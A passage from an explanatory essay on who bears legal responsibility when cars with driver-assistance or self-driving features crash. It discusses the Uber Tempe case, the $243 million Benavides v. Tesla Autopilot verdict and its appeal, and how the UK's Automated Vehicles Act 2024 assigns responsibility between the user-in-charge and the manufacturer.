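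The Tempe case therefore fits the second part of Elish's definition better than the first. Vasquez had enough control to deserve blame, but only she faced a criminal penalty. Her guilt didn't have to reduce Uber's, since a court can convict two parties for contributing to one death. Polk gave no reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether she thought Uber had been careful enough or that its failings, however serious, were not criminal.

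### A jury divides the fault

A civil court can divide responsibility by percentage, as a Miami jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to pick up a phone he had dropped, according to Engadget's *A judge ruled Tesla still has to pay $243 million*. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and hit an SUV parked at the roadside. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides died, and Angulo was severely injured.

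Unlike Vasquez, McGee was a customer with no employer to train or supervise him, so his beliefs about Autopilot depended much more on how Tesla had designed and described it. Tesla argued that it had never meant Autopilot to replace a driver's attention. The law firm Hanson Bridgett contrasts this with the "bold claims" in Tesla's descriptions of the feature, though it notes that the court criticised the plaintiffs for taking some statements out of context.

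Before the trial, the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla had successfully blamed the driver in an earlier trial over a fatal crash, but that driver had been drinking and was himself suing the company. Benavides and Angulo had not been driving, so Tesla couldn't blame them for the crash.

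In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Tesla has to pay only its share of the compensation for the victims' losses. The jury valued the suffering of Benavides's parents at $59 million, so Tesla owes them about $19.5 million. It owes Angulo another $23.1 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla also owes $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish it and deter similar conduct. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

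Tesla, which had a third of the fault, was ordered to pay about $243 million, over 80% of it in punitive damages. Tesla says that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek (2026). If the limit applies to Tesla's share of the compensation, the total Tesla owes would fall to about $170 million.

Whether Tesla's marketing contributed to the crash depends on whether McGee would have reached for his phone in an ordinary car. Drivers did this long before Autopilot, and if he would have done it anyway, the marketing did not cause the crash, although a better system for detecting inattention might still have prevented it. If he did it because he trusted the car to stop, Tesla helped create the risk. The jury heard the evidence on this, but it also knew the outcome, as did the mock jurors who judged radiologists.

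Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as quoted in The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

A manufacturers' association supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Each group has a financial interest in its position. The lawyers' argument is stronger where a manufacturer can reduce the risk cheaply, for instance by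 making the car respond sooner when a driver looks away, and weaker where only removing the feature would have helped.

In September, the victims' side told the court that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

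### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. While the system is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself.

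For example, if Priya is reading a book on the motorway in an authorised car when it speeds through roadworks, prosecutors can't charge her with speeding. The regulator can investigate the company instead, and fine it or suspend the car's authorisation. Priya is still responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

Her protection has a time limit. If the car can't handle the road ahead, it must alert her and give her a set period to take over. Once that period ends, she is responsible for the driving again, even if she has fallen asleep. Under the Act, she therefore has to respond to an alert and understand the traffic within the time allowed, but she doesn't have to watch the road continuously, which the research suggests people do badly. If the period is too short, she could still end up in Elish's crumple zone, blamed for a crash she had little chance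 of preventing.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both cars relied on the driver to watch the road and so could not have qualified as self-driving. The Act does address the confusion alleged in the Tesla case, by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself if the government hasn't authorised it as self-driving.

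Under an earlier law, from 2018, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first, so an injured pedestrian would not have to wait for a court to divide the fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

In 2025 the government aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. A British driver who picks up her phone in a Level 2 car can still be prosecuted like any other driver, even if the car was steering well at the time.
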